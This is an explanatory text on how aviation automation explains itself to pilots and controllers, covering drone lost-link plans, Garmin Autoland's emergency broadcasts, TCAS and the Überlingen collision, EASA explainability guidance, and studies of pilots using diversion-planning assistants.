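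A drone needs a conditional plan more than an airliner does. Its pilot controls it from the ground over a radio link, and if the link fails, nobody can steer the aircraft or give it a new clearance. Operators of large drones therefore program a response in advance and agree on it with air traffic control. The drone might continue on its last clearance for a few minutes, fly to a holding point, circle there while trying to reconnect, and then fly home and land.

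When a drone loses the link to its remote pilot, it can change its transponder code to 7400, which indicates the lost link but not what the drone will do next. The agreed plan describes the next action, but a controller has to have it at hand or get it from the remote pilot by telephone. The plan can easily leave the timing vague. A drone flying at 180 knots covers 6 nautical miles if it waits two minutes before turning for its holding point and 15 if it waits five, so a controller who knows the route but not the delay would have to protect a long stretch of airspace.

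The plan may also have gone out of date since its last update. A holding point that was empty when the operator filed the plan may now be full of traffic or storms, and the drone will go there anyway. But because a drone that has lost its link follows only its program, the controller can clear other aircraft out of its way with some confidence, provided that the controller has been given the same program that is on board.

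### Autoland's emergency calls

Garmin, which makes avionics, designed its Autoland system for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer land. The system chooses an airport, flies there and lands. Garmin says the system considers weather, terrain and the runway, among other things, when choosing. Autoland broadcasts to air traffic control in a synthetic voice but doesn't take instructions over the radio.

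The first complete emergency use of Garmin Autoland came on 20 December 2025. A twin-engined Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. It landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that Garmin confirmed this. The FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that the emergency system had been activated, and it opened an investigation.

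ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) describes a radio recording in which an automated voice gave the aircraft's registration and the words "pilot incapacitation". The voice announced a landing at the nearest suitable airport and kept the controller updated on the aircraft's distance from the runway. These messages gave the controller most of the information needed to move other traffic and keep the runway clear.

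The stated reason, pilot incapacitation, was wrong. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, both pilots had put on oxygen masks immediately and neither was incapacitated. Autoland had engaged by itself when the cabin altitude, a measure of how thin the air inside is, passed a set limit. The crew then chose to leave it on. In *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* (Ryan), the operator's chief executive blames the automated messages for early reports that the pilots couldn't fly. AVweb had put the error in its headline, *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, and ABC News corrected its own story.

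Autoland detected a loss of cabin pressure and broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated, though nothing on board had established this. Incapacitation is a reasonable fear at 23,000 feet without cabin pressure, and it is the emergency Autoland is designed for. The error resembles the turbulence message that a faulty sensor triggers in smooth air, except that here the sensor was right and the designers' inference was wrong. "Cabin pressure lost, emergency landing system active, crew condition unknown" would have been accurate and about as short.

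The difference matters to a controller because conscious pilots can change the plan. The operator said its crew were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned. A controller who believes the pilots are unconscious has reason to expect the aircraft to do exactly what was announced, and little reason to keep asking the pilots what they intend. The message also omitted the loss of pressure. A controller who knew about it would have understood why the aircraft had to descend and might have expected the crew to recover in thicker air.

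None of this seems to have affected the outcome. An aircraft that lands itself gets priority even if its pilots are conscious and only being cautious, because in an emergency it is safer to assume the worse case. The FAA's statement that the pilot had lost contact may explain why nobody on board corrected the broadcast. Still, the messages described an aircraft with no working pilot when it had two, and the controller had no information except what came over the radio.

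### Merlin's replies to a controller

Autoland announces a decision it has already made, while the American start-up Merlin Labs is testing a system that takes instructions and answers them. In *AI is learning to fly airplanes*, the CNN correspondent Pete Muntean describes flying in the company's experimental Cessna Caravan from Quonset State Airport in Rhode Island in May 2026. A language model listened to a mock air traffic controller and replied over the radio in a computerised female voice. After the test pilot said "Authorize", the aircraft began to turn. It later flew the approach and landed in a slight crosswind while the pilot kept his hands off the controls.

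Muntean doesn't quote the replies, but on an ordinary frequency a pilot answers an instruction with a readback, repeating the new heading, level or speed. The pilot thereby announces an intention and lets the controller catch a misheard number before the aircraft acts on it. The pilot doesn't need to give a reason, because the controller gave the instruction and knows its purpose. A synthetic voice that reads back accurately gives the controller everything a human pilot normally would.

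When an aircraft can't comply with an instruction, the controller needs to know why, so pilots say "unable" and usually give a reason. The controller might offer a different heading after hearing "unable, weather", or leave the aircraft at its current altitude if the pilot answers a climb instruction with "unable, performance". If a system could only repeat or refuse instructions, the controller would have to guess which alternative to offer. In Muntean's account, the aircraft followed the instruction, and the controller was part of the test. Refusing an instruction would test Merlin's radio voice more than a routine turn would. Merlin says it has completed hundreds of test flights as it works towards FAA certification.

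Requiring the pilot to "Authorize" a turn adds a complication that a human crew doesn't have. The pilot approves the turn inside the cockpit, where the controller can't hear it. If the voice reads back a heading before the pilot has approved, the controller has heard about a turn the aircraft isn't yet committed to. If the pilot then declines, perhaps because of a cloud in the way, someone has to transmit a correction before the controller relies on the turn to keep two aircraft apart.

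## How long an explanation can be, and when it should come

The full turbulence message, from the report of rough air 40 miles ahead to the reminder about ATC, has 34 words. Read aloud at 150 words a minute, with the numbers spoken as words, it takes about 16 seconds. The short version, "Turbulence: slowing to Mach 0.76 until smooth. Tell ATC", takes about five. A crew in calm cruise has time for the full message, but may not have time for even the short one when the turbulence starts.

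EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, describes a trade-off in how detailed an explanation should be. A detailed explanation helps users understand the system but takes mental effort to process, which is a problem when the situation is critical. A very short one may leave them puzzled, which also slows them down. Objectives EXP-13 to EXP-16 deal with this choice. They are only guidance so far, but EASA is basing its AI rulemaking on the paper and has opened a first proposal to three months of comment, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025).

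### How much detail

Under EXP-13, a company should choose a level of detail that suits the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system. A novice may need background that would only delay an experienced pilot. Explanations should be concise when time is short and can be fuller when the workload is low.

Trust is a less reliable guide to how much detail an explanation needs. EASA observes that a user who trusts the system may accept fewer details, while a distrustful one may ask for more. This is plausible, but a designer who matches detail to trust will give the least evidence to the pilots who are least inclined to check. The message should at least include the trigger, however much the crew trusts the system.

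Under EXP-14, users should be able to adjust the level of detail if the system can be customised. EASA describes three ways of setting it: the designer fixes a default, the user chooses a setting in advance, or the system adapts to the context within limits set by the designer. Automatic adaptation would save a busy crew from having to change a setting, but it could also confuse them. If a message gave no end condition, they might not know whether the automation had none or the software had left it out to save time. A designer could avoid this by always shortening messages in the same order, for example dropping the source first and never dropping the trigger, and teaching pilots that order.

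### Before, during or after the action

Under EXP-15, the company should define when an explanation will be available. EASA wants the crew to know beforehand about any action that affects how they conduct the flight. Its example is a system that can lower the landing gear. The gear adds a lot of drag, so the aircraft slows down or needs more thrust. A crew that learned of the change from the noise might suspect a fault. Advance notice avoids startling them and gives them time to react, whether or not they also have to acknowledge the message.

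The more an action concerns the next few moments, the earlier the automation should tell the user about it. Information about long-term strategy can come while the system is acting. In the turbulence example, the automation should tell the crew about the drop to Mach 0.76 before it happens. If a long slowdown might eventually affect the choice of airport, the automation can mention that once the aircraft has slowed.

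EASA also lists cases where the explanation can wait until afterwards, but its guidance on them is inconsistent. Under EXP-13, users in a time-critical situation need a concise explanation, while under EXP-15 they have "no need or benefit" from one in real time. The right approach probably depends on whether the user could still act differently after hearing the reason. For example, an explanation can help a pilot who has ten seconds to reject a wrong speed change, but not one who has five seconds to begin avoiding a collision.

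Under EXP-16, users should be able to get further explanation on request. This suits secondary details, such as the age of a turbulence report. It can't replace the first message, because people ask only when they suspect something needs explaining. In Norman's re-run of the fuel leak, for example, the second officer never noticed the turned control wheel and so had no reason to ask about it.

Some of the explanation can come before the flight. EASA uses the term *latent explainability* for what users learn about a system in training and later use to work out why it behaves as it does. A pilot who has learned why aircraft slow down in rough air needs to be told only what triggered the slowdown. Airlines can also tell crews in advance how they have customised a system. But if the training leaves something out, every explanation that relies on that knowledge will be incomplete, as with the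 Asiana instructors who did not know what the autothrottle would do.

### TCAS, a command without a reason

Pilots get almost all of the explanation for the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) from training. The equipment interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will reach its closest point. If one may become a threat, a synthetic voice calls "traffic, traffic". When the crew hear this traffic advisory, they should look for the other aircraft and get ready in case they have to avoid it.

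If the threat continues, the system issues a resolution advisory, which consists of a spoken command such as "climb, climb" and a display of the required vertical speed. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. TCAS calculates these commands on the assumption that a pilot begins to respond within about five seconds.

The command can work without an explanation because TCAS has one purpose and a small set of vertical manoeuvres, so a pilot who hears "climb" already knows that another aircraft is dangerously close. A traffic advisory has usually alerted the crew to that aircraft some seconds earlier. Pilots are also unlikely to find a better manoeuvre in the time available. *ACAS*, a page of guidance for controllers, notes that TCAS has more accurate altitude data than radar and re-evaluates the strength of an advisory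 every second.

The command itself still has to be clear. One advisory, "adjust vertical speed", always meant to climb or descend less steeply. In *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts*, Learmount describes an Airbus A319 crew who received it while climbing to 26,000 feet. The pilot climbed much faster instead, and a near-collision followed. A later version of the software uses "level off, level off", which is just as short but states what the crew should do.

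Training has to cover everything else, and it has not always done so. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) says in its guidance *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* that several operational problems during the introduction of ACAS were attributed to deficient crew training.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 with 60 passengers collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. A controller in Zurich was handling both. The German accident investigation bureau reconstructed the last minute in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

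| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly because of crossing traffic |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, just as the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
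| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The instructor, who was in command, answered that the controller was guiding them down. The crew had two opposite commands, and only the controller had given a reason. The wording of their operations manual also gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The international rules of the air, as ICAO quoted them in a letter to member states, left the pilot responsible for taking whatever action would "best avert a collision", but the crew had very little time or information to judge which action that was.

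The BFU found that the Tupolev crew, in deciding to keep descending, did not take into account the likelihood that the Boeing had received a complementary command. A slightly longer advisory, such as "Climb, other aircraft descending", would have told them. But the equivalent message in the Boeing, "Descend, other aircraft climbing", would have been false, because the Tupolev was descending too. TCAS can coordinate the two commands but can't guarantee that both pilots will follow them. The BFU's remedy, which needs no extra words in the cockpit, was a rule that pilots should follow the advisory even if a controller instructs them otherwise, and should never manoeuvre against it.

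The controller did not know about either command. Once he saw the Tupolev start to descend, he believed he had solved the conflict and turned back to a delayed Airbus on another screen and frequency. His radar could not have shown the Boeing's descent before its update at 21:35:12. He also missed the Boeing crew's radio report. Both pilots had transmitted at once, which made the first part unintelligible, and a call from the Airbus covered the rest.

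Better information about TCAS would have addressed only part of this. According to the BFU, the immediate causes were that air traffic control noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew manoeuvred against the advisory. The controller was working alone while technicians had taken the main radar computer offline, and he didn't know that his visual conflict alert was unavailable. The alert would have warned him almost two minutes before he spoke to the Tupolev's crew.

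### Sending advisories to the controller

The BFU also recommended that ICAO start developing an automatic link to send resolution advisories to controllers. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, was already studying the idea. Its *FARADS (Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study)* (2007) estimates that an en-route controller who depends on the pilot's radio call learns of an advisory after 30 seconds on average. With a Mode S radar link, the controller would know within nine seconds in 95% of cases. Both figures come from a model that adds up the delays in the equipment and in human perception.

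At 21:35:05, nine seconds after the Überlingen advisories, the controller had already begun his second instruction to descend, so nobody could have relied on the link to prevent either instruction. It might have given him 27 seconds to withdraw them if he was looking at the right screen. The Boeing crew's call came 23 seconds after the advisories, quicker than the later average.

In 2003, 30 controllers from ten centres watched recorded scenarios with advisories on the screen, and EUROCONTROL's *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (2009) records that most saw clear operational benefits. In a second experiment, 12 en-route controllers handled simulated traffic themselves. In 48 runs they twice gave a clearance that contradicted an advisory, both times without the link. EUROCONTROL rightly considered two cases too few to support a conclusion. Controllers with the link understood the encounter better,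 but may have been less aware of other aircraft in the sector.

The argument for the link is that it could stop a controller from contradicting TCAS, reduce radio calls during the encounter and help prevent follow-up conflicts. But false reports would undermine trust, and a pilot's report might disagree with the one on the screen. Some advisories also do not require the pilot to depart from the clearance, so the screen would draw attention to an aircraft that was doing what the controller expected. A EUROCONTROL stakeholder consultation group doubted the system's reliability in dense traffic and wanted the benefits weighed against the costs. The radar equipment would cost little extra because Mode S already includes the messages, but the control centres' software would have to change.

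Showing controllers a resolution advisory on a screen also raises a legal problem. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, a controller must leave an aircraft's flight path alone once its pilot reports an advisory. The controller stops being responsible for separation when the pilot makes that report, or when the aircraft departs from its clearance to follow the advisory. A controller who saw the advisory before either happened would know not to interfere but would still be responsible for keeping the aircraft apart.

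In *Thinking about downlink of resolution advisories from airborne collision avoidance systems*, Brooker argues for the simplest display that improves safety, preferably of a type that controllers already use. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink on the controller working position* summarizes later simulations in Langen, Germany, which confirmed that downlinking advisories to controllers is feasible but gave no conclusive results on the procedure, the display or the gain in safety. The simulations could not reproduce authentic advisories. The undated reference article *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* notes that ICAO has no provisions for how controllers should use the downlink.

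### Voice, text or graphics

Speech reaches a pilot who is looking elsewhere, which is why TCAS uses it. But listeners have to take it in at the speaker's pace and can't go back over it. Speech on the radio also occupies a frequency that every aircraft in the sector shares. The controller's first instruction to the Tupolev took just under eight seconds, and nobody else could usefully speak during that time. A synthetic voice inside the cockpit leaves the frequency free but may talk over a clearance.

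If a system speaks natural language, EASA wants it to take turns with the user and stay silent when the user is busy, unless the message is urgent. If the pilot is talking to a controller, the system can display the information instead. Users must also be able to switch the speech off. EASA compares free conversation with a fixed spoken syntax like the one used on the radio, where the listener knows to expect a parameter and then its value. Fixed syntax leaves less room for misunderstanding, but users have to remember the permitted commands.

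Pilots can read text when they are free, and reread it if necessary. Silent reading is also faster than speech. At 240 words a minute, roughly normal for plain prose, the 34-word turbulence message takes about nine seconds. But pilots have to look at text to get the message, and it is easy to miss, as Asiana 214's crew missed the green box around HOLD. Sending text over a data link keeps the voice frequency clear, but the answer may take longer. The Pacific controller who assigned Mach 0.80 by text replied within a minute, which is soon enough for turbulence but too late for an imminent collision.

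Graphics are better for showing where things are. The solution-space diagram, for example, shows which headings are blocked much faster than a list could. Graphics are less useful for deciding what to do. The Tupolev's crew had been discussing the other aircraft on their TCAS display for more than a minute and a half before the first advisory, but they still disagreed about which command to follow.

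Comparisons of how quickly people understand the same aviation message in each form would be more useful than delivery times. Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, reviewed the literature with air traffic control in mind. They found that people trust speech, text and graphics alike as ways of interacting with AI, but trust is little guide to how quickly people understand a message. Until someone measures that speed for the task in question, combining the channels seems sensible, with a short spoken phrase to get attention and text for the details.

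### Layers with time limits

According to construal level theory, from psychology, people think of a remote or unlikely event abstractly, in terms of its goals and general features, and of a near one in concrete detail. In 2022, McDermott and Folds used the theory to arrange military information in six layers, from a headline that takes about ten seconds to absorb to a complete record that takes over an hour.

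The EU-funded HAIKU project has applied this idea to AI assistants for six uses in cockpits, control towers and airports. Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, work through one of them, an assistant for the tower at Alicante in Spain. It estimates when each arrival will land and suggests the order of landings and takeoffs that finishes soonest on the single runway. The explanations have four layers, each of which adds to the one before:

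| Layer | What it adds | Target time to absorb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected traffic | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | The new sequence and a short reason | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The steps and data behind the change | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | A log of the session's changes, for use afterwards | 1 to 5 minutes |

Venditti and colleagues expect controllers to use layer 2 most. When a controller points at an aircraft's number in the sequence, a line of text shows the aircraft's expected runway time and, after a change, its new position. The sample wording is closer to an announcement than an explanation because it leaves out the cause of the change, such as an arrival slowing unexpectedly or a departing aircraft starting its engines. A controller who wants the cause has to click through to layer 3, which may take up to a minute.

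The theory also fits the design imperfectly. It predicts that people think about near events in concrete detail, but the assistant gives the least detail when traffic is busiest and the decision is closest. The layers depend on how much time the controller has, which is enough to justify them without the theory.

Controllers have tried the layers only in early sessions with rough prototypes, where their feedback led the designers to remove some levels. Venditti and colleagues planned a final session with a realistic prototype for the end of 2025. The times in the table are design targets, and the paper does not report how long controllers took to absorb each layer.

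### The turbulence message at three lengths

If the aircraft hits unexpected turbulence, the crew has only seconds. The automation can say "Turbulence, slowing to Mach 0.76", which takes about three seconds, and show "until smooth, tell ATC" on the screen. If the pilots are on the radio, a brief tone and on-screen text can replace the voice. If ATC has assigned the speed, the spoken message should include that too.

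If another aircraft has reported the turbulence 40 miles ahead, the crew has about five minutes before reaching it and can easily spare a minute. The automation can display the full message before it acts, so the pilots have time to object to the speed or ask for another level. They could also open a further line, such as "Reported by aircraft at your level, 10 minutes ago. Expected delay 30 seconds." The automation doesn't need to speak any of this.

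After the flight, the explanation can be a timed record:

"At 14:06:10, the shaking passed the limit of 0.20 g. At 14:06:12, the target speed changed from Mach 0.80 to 0.76. The crew told ATC at 14:07. By 14:11, the shaking was back below the limit, and at 14:16 the target speed returned to Mach 0.80."

An engineer can compare this explanation with the sensor data to check that the stated trigger was real. An instructor can use it to show pilots why the aircraft stayed slow for five minutes after the bumps stopped. Crews who learn about that delay in training will understand "until smooth" when they see it in flight.

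## Experiments with pilots

Much of the research on how pilots use explanations concerns diversions, when a flight has to land somewhere other than its planned destination. Software can compare the weather, runways and distances for dozens of airports in seconds, while a crew may need many minutes. But the crew still has to decide whether to accept the software's choice, and a mistake can do far more harm than taking longer than necessary to decide.

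### NASA's flight planner

*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, 2016) reported an experiment with the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner. This NASA program estimates the risk of sending an aircraft to each runway within 200 nautical miles and recommends the best one.

Twelve airline pilots, all but one with over 10,000 flying hours, worked at a simulated ground station. They played a kind of dispatcher who can reroute aircraft without consulting anyone, a job that doesn't exist yet. Each pilot went through six scenarios and had little time in each to land six aircraft.

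The planner's message came in three versions. The first gave only the recommended airport and runway, with basic details such as the runway's length and the type of approach. The second added the probability of landing at the first attempt, for example 55%. The third also gave reasons, based on conditions along the route, on the approach and at the runway. In every version, pilots could look up the weather broadcasts and approach charts behind the recommendation. The best airport offered an 80–100% chance of landing at the first attempt for half the aircraft (low risk) and a 40–65% chance for the others (high risk).

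On a questionnaire, pilots trusted the planner most when it gave reasons and least when it gave only the airport. They also checked it less when it gave more information. With the airport alone, they looked up the weather or the approach chart for 61–65% of recommendations. With a probability, whether or not reasons came with it, they did so for 28–34% of low-risk aircraft and 41–44% of high-risk ones. The table shows how often they looked at other airports:

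| | Airport only | With probability | With probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |

The probability seems to account for almost all of the difference, because adding reasons barely changed how much pilots checked. This fits Chen's suggestion that a proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough when time is short.

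Sadler and colleagues were puzzled that pilots seemed to accept the planner's risk estimates but, when the risk was high, did not trust it to have found the best airport. This may be because a riskier airport leaves more room for a better alternative. If an airport offers a 95% chance of landing at the first attempt, another can be at most 5 percentage points better, so looking further is hardly worth the time, but if it offers 55%, another could be up to 45 points better.

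Pilots followed 79–95% of the low-risk recommendations and 73–86% of the high-risk ones, depending on the version. The abstract lists higher agreement as an effect of transparency, but the effect was not statistically significant.

The experiment can't show whether more trust led to better decisions. The planner always recommended the best airport available by its own calculation, so pilots had no wrong recommendations to catch. The results therefore cover accepting good advice, which is only half of calibrated reliance. Checking less did no harm here, and it would help someone who has to land six aircraft. However, the probability came from the same calculation as the recommendation. If the planner had used an old wind report, it could have chosen the wrong runway and given it a 95% chance. The pilots would then have needed the weather broadcast, which they were looking up about half as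 often.

### NASA's ground station

The planner was part of a longer NASA project on flying airliners with one pilot on board and help from the ground. *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, reviews the project's experiments. In the first, ten crews each handled diversions both side by side and from separate rooms. When the pilots were apart, they seemed less sure who had control of the aircraft, or whether the other was entering an altitude. Side by side, they could tell much of this by watching each other's hands, but an automated system gives no such cues unless its designers provide them.

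In a later trial, five dispatchers and five pilots used an early version of the ground station. One participant couldn't always tell whether the planner was putting weather, distance or time first, and so relied more on personal judgement.

NASA's researchers then tried to make the automation behave more like a crew member, using three principles from airline teamwork training. The first is transparency, which here means the automation gives the reasons for its recommendations. The second is two-way communication. The person and the automation should be able to exchange goals, the reasons for a plan and their confidence in it, in a shared language as brief as radio phraseology. The third is that the human is in charge of execution and can delegate work by calling a "play", a plan agreed in advance for a certain kind of event that divides the tasks between the person and the automation.

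*A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, 2017) describes a ground station built on these principles. If a passenger fell ill, the operator could call the medical emergency play. A checklist then appeared with the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue, and the planner gave extra weight to flight time and medical care. In one case it recommended Cheyenne, where a trauma centre was 3 nautical miles from the airport. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre was further from the airport. An operator who thought flight time mattered more could move a slider to increase its weight and run the search again.

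This is a good operational explanation because the operator can see the planner's trade-offs and disagree with them. The new table gives distances and descriptions in place of the abstract scores that the planner had previously shown for some factors. According to slides by Brandt, Russell and colleagues with the same title, pilots had found the numerical output misleading. A 55% chance of landing at the first attempt could easily mislead a hurried reader, because the other 45% covers abandoned approaches, not crashes.

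Four dispatchers and two pilots tried the station with and without the new features. After about three and a half hours of training, they spent 50 minutes on each version, following up to 30 aircraft and making about six diversions. All six preferred the version with the features, giving it an average of 8.5 on a scale where 9 was the strongest preference. They rated their confidence that their own choices were appropriate at 7.8 out of 9 with the features and 6.3 without, the only significant difference in the ratings they gave after each session. Their ratings of the planner's recommendations rose from 5.3 to 6.7, but with so few people this could be chance.

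Six people can establish little about which version operators prefer. If the features made no difference and each person picked a version at random, all six would pick the same one about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶), and at least five would agree about 22% of the time. Only a unanimous preference is therefore convincing. Even if all six preferred the features, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all operators who prefer them would run from 54% to 100%, so the majority could be slight.

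The preference also doesn't show that reasons helped. The participants could tell which version had the new features and may have wanted to be encouraging. The features came as a package, so the sliders or the electronic checklist could account for most of the effect. Both versions displayed the planner's reasons for the recommended airport, so the comparison didn't test the effect of removing them.

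The slides report that participants didn't always understand the goal of a play. They had a list of who would do what, but when they didn't know the goal, they would have had trouble judging whether the plan still made sense as conditions changed.

By 2018, the team had moved the features to a tablet in a cockpit simulator, where twelve airline pilots each flew three scenarios with them and three without. The pilots again preferred having them. Battiste and colleagues found no difference in ratings of situation awareness, workload or trust, although they wrote in their abstract that pilots reported a lower workload. On the ground station, both ratings and eye-tracking had indicated a lower workload. The cockpit experiment therefore confirms the preference but not the reduction in workload, though an experiment with only twelve pilots could easily miss a modest effect.

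### What pilots said they needed

*Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, 2021) reports long interviews with four experienced pilots. Three were test pilots with a fighter background and one had flown for an airline, so the group wasn't typical of airline pilots.

These pilots save effort by looking for departures from what they expect. One said he only checks that the hydraulic pressure is in the green range, and doesn't work out whether a reading of 270 bar is correct. Likewise, they wanted explanations above all when a system suggested something they wouldn't have done. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a design guideline. Following it would spare crews many needless messages, but a bad suggestion that looks normal would come without an explanation.

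The pilots worried less about explanations than about automation that becomes a burden when a situation is too complex for it. One had tried a prototype assistant that couldn't plan ahead, and said he would throw a co-pilot like that off his flight deck. Another complained about systems that keep asking the pilot what he is doing. Zhang and colleagues recommended letting pilots state their intentions, and bypass or override the system, with almost no effort.

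Zhang and colleagues were confident that more interviews would have given similar results. Interviews with four people are weak evidence for that, but a larger study three years later supported much of what they said and showed more precisely what pilots want explained.

### A recommendation or continuous support

In a study with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways an assistant can help pilots choose an airport in an emergency. The assistant can recommend an airport when the emergency begins, and the pilot then works backwards to check it. Or it can point out problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, so that the pilot already has a plan when something goes wrong.

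Each pilot flew alone in an Airbus A320 simulator with a tablet beside it. The tablet listed the surrounding airports with their runways, weather and flight times, and the fuel that would be left on arrival. Zhang and colleagues assigned eight pilots to each of four versions:

- The baseline version showed only this table, and only after the emergency began.
- The recommendation version marked up to three airports after the emergency began. Yellow and red highlights showed which criteria an airport barely met or failed.
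- The continuous version was available throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, but never recommended an airport.
- The combined version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

All the pilots flew the same three scenarios. In the first, an engine failed after takeoff from Geneva. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. In the third, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing.

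The Hamburg scenario included a problem that the assistant overlooked. Its top recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative, but other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert there and fill it up. Zhang and colleagues had told the pilots that the assistant considered only what was in the table, so the pilots had to think of this traffic themselves. Anyone who did was told that Hanover was running out of room.

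| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Time saved after the engine failure, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

The recommendation clearly did some harm, because the difference between six pilots and one is statistically significant. Continuous support looks safer, but the evidence is weak. Zhang and colleagues compared each version only with the baseline. If continuous support were no safer than recommendations, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between six and four about 30% of the time, and at least as large as the one between six and three about 16% of the time.

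The highlights were also a poor explanation in this scenario. The system marked some airports, including Berlin, in red because their runways were slightly wet. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runways in a few words or didn't mention them. Many pilots with highlights also considered the runways safe but found the red hard to ignore, and one said it had made him look at Hanover. So the colour steered pilots towards a worse airport even in the version without recommendations. The highlights were accurate about the runways, but the pilots needed a line such as "Traffic at Hanover not checked".

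Hanover is also a case that the 2021 guideline would miss, because the recommendation wouldn't have surprised most pilots. Only two of the eight pilots who received recommendations thought of the traffic, and both had first looked for their own options.

All three forms of support saved time after the engine failure, although the 85-second saving from recommendations alone fell just short of statistical significance. Zhang and colleagues started timing when a pilot opened the assistant or switched it to emergency mode. By then, pilots with continuous support had spent several minutes with the table, so part of their saving came from thinking done before the timing began.

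In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone. Zhang and colleagues count this as significant, but only at a 10% threshold. Many of the faster pilots had already picked Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots with recommendations alone got the same recommendation but had to check it from scratch. All but one of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight with the baseline, so the assistant had little influence on where they went. Decision times for the Hamburg closure, which wasn't urgent, did not differ significantly.

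When the assistant didn't recommend their favourite airport, some pilots relaxed criteria they considered unimportant until it did, and took this as confirmation. A recommendation is weak evidence that a pilot's choice is right if the pilot can adjust the criteria until he gets it, which also matters for NASA's sliders. One pilot couldn't get his airport recommended however he changed the criteria, and that made him reconsider. A designer could still prompt pilots to reconsider by also displaying what the system recommended before they changed anything.

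In interviews afterwards, 30 of the 32 pilots said the most useful feature was having so much information in one place. Seventeen were in favour of recommendations and 11 were against. Only three asked why the system had recommended a particular airport, while 17 wanted to know exactly what its figures included, such as whether the flight time included the approach and whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. The pilots wanted explanations, as in 2021, but mostly of what the figures meant.

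Several pilots suggested that the system should withhold its recommendation until the pilot had decided. One compared this with crew discussions, in which the first officer may simply agree if the captain gives an opinion first. Showing the system's recommendation first could have the same effect on the pilot.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that airliners have two pilots, and a second pilot might well have mentioned the traffic at Hanover. Thirty of the participants were first officers and their median age was 31, so captains who had handled more diversions might also have done better.

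### Letting the pilot state a goal

NASA's sliders let an operator correct the planner's priorities. Thales, which makes avionics, and the aircraft manufacturer Embraer have worked with French researchers on an assistant that prompts for the priorities first. They call these priorities "operational intentions", although they are goals rather than committed actions. The work is part of HAIKU, the European project that also produced the tower assistant for Alicante.

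In 2024, Hentati, Letouze and colleagues described the first tests in *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*. The pilot uses an on-screen triangle to rank passenger comfort, airline profitability and "pilot cognitive comfort", meaning the mental effort a route demands. An assistant proposes routes and scores each one against these goals, with more detail on request. A pilot who puts passenger comfort first can see how much comfort a detour around turbulence adds and what it costs the airline.

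The display shows safety as a fixed grey bar at 100%, because every route has to meet requirements such as the legal fuel minimum. Because the bar is fixed, pilots can't trade safety for profit, but "100%" may suggest that a route carries no risk.

Six airline pilots, with about 9,000 flying hours each on average, talked their way through simulated reroutes on a flight from Marseille to Munich in four kinds of weather. They tried three assistants based on EASA's levels:

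- The decision-support assistant proposed three routes, all chosen for the pilot's first goal.
- The cooperative assistant proposed a single route for minor threats and otherwise worked like the first.
- The collaborative assistant proposed two routes. One spread the losses on the other two goals as evenly as possible, while the other weighed those losses against the gain on the first goal.

The ratings don't support Hentati and colleagues' expectation that each step towards teamwork would improve decisions. Pilots found the decision-support assistant the most useful overall and the cooperative one the least, although all three scored above 5 out of 10. Trust in AI averaged 2.75 out of 5 and hardly changed. Because only six pilots took part, Hentati and colleagues rightly treated these results as trends. The assistants also differed in how many routes they offered, so the pilots may simply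 have liked having a choice.

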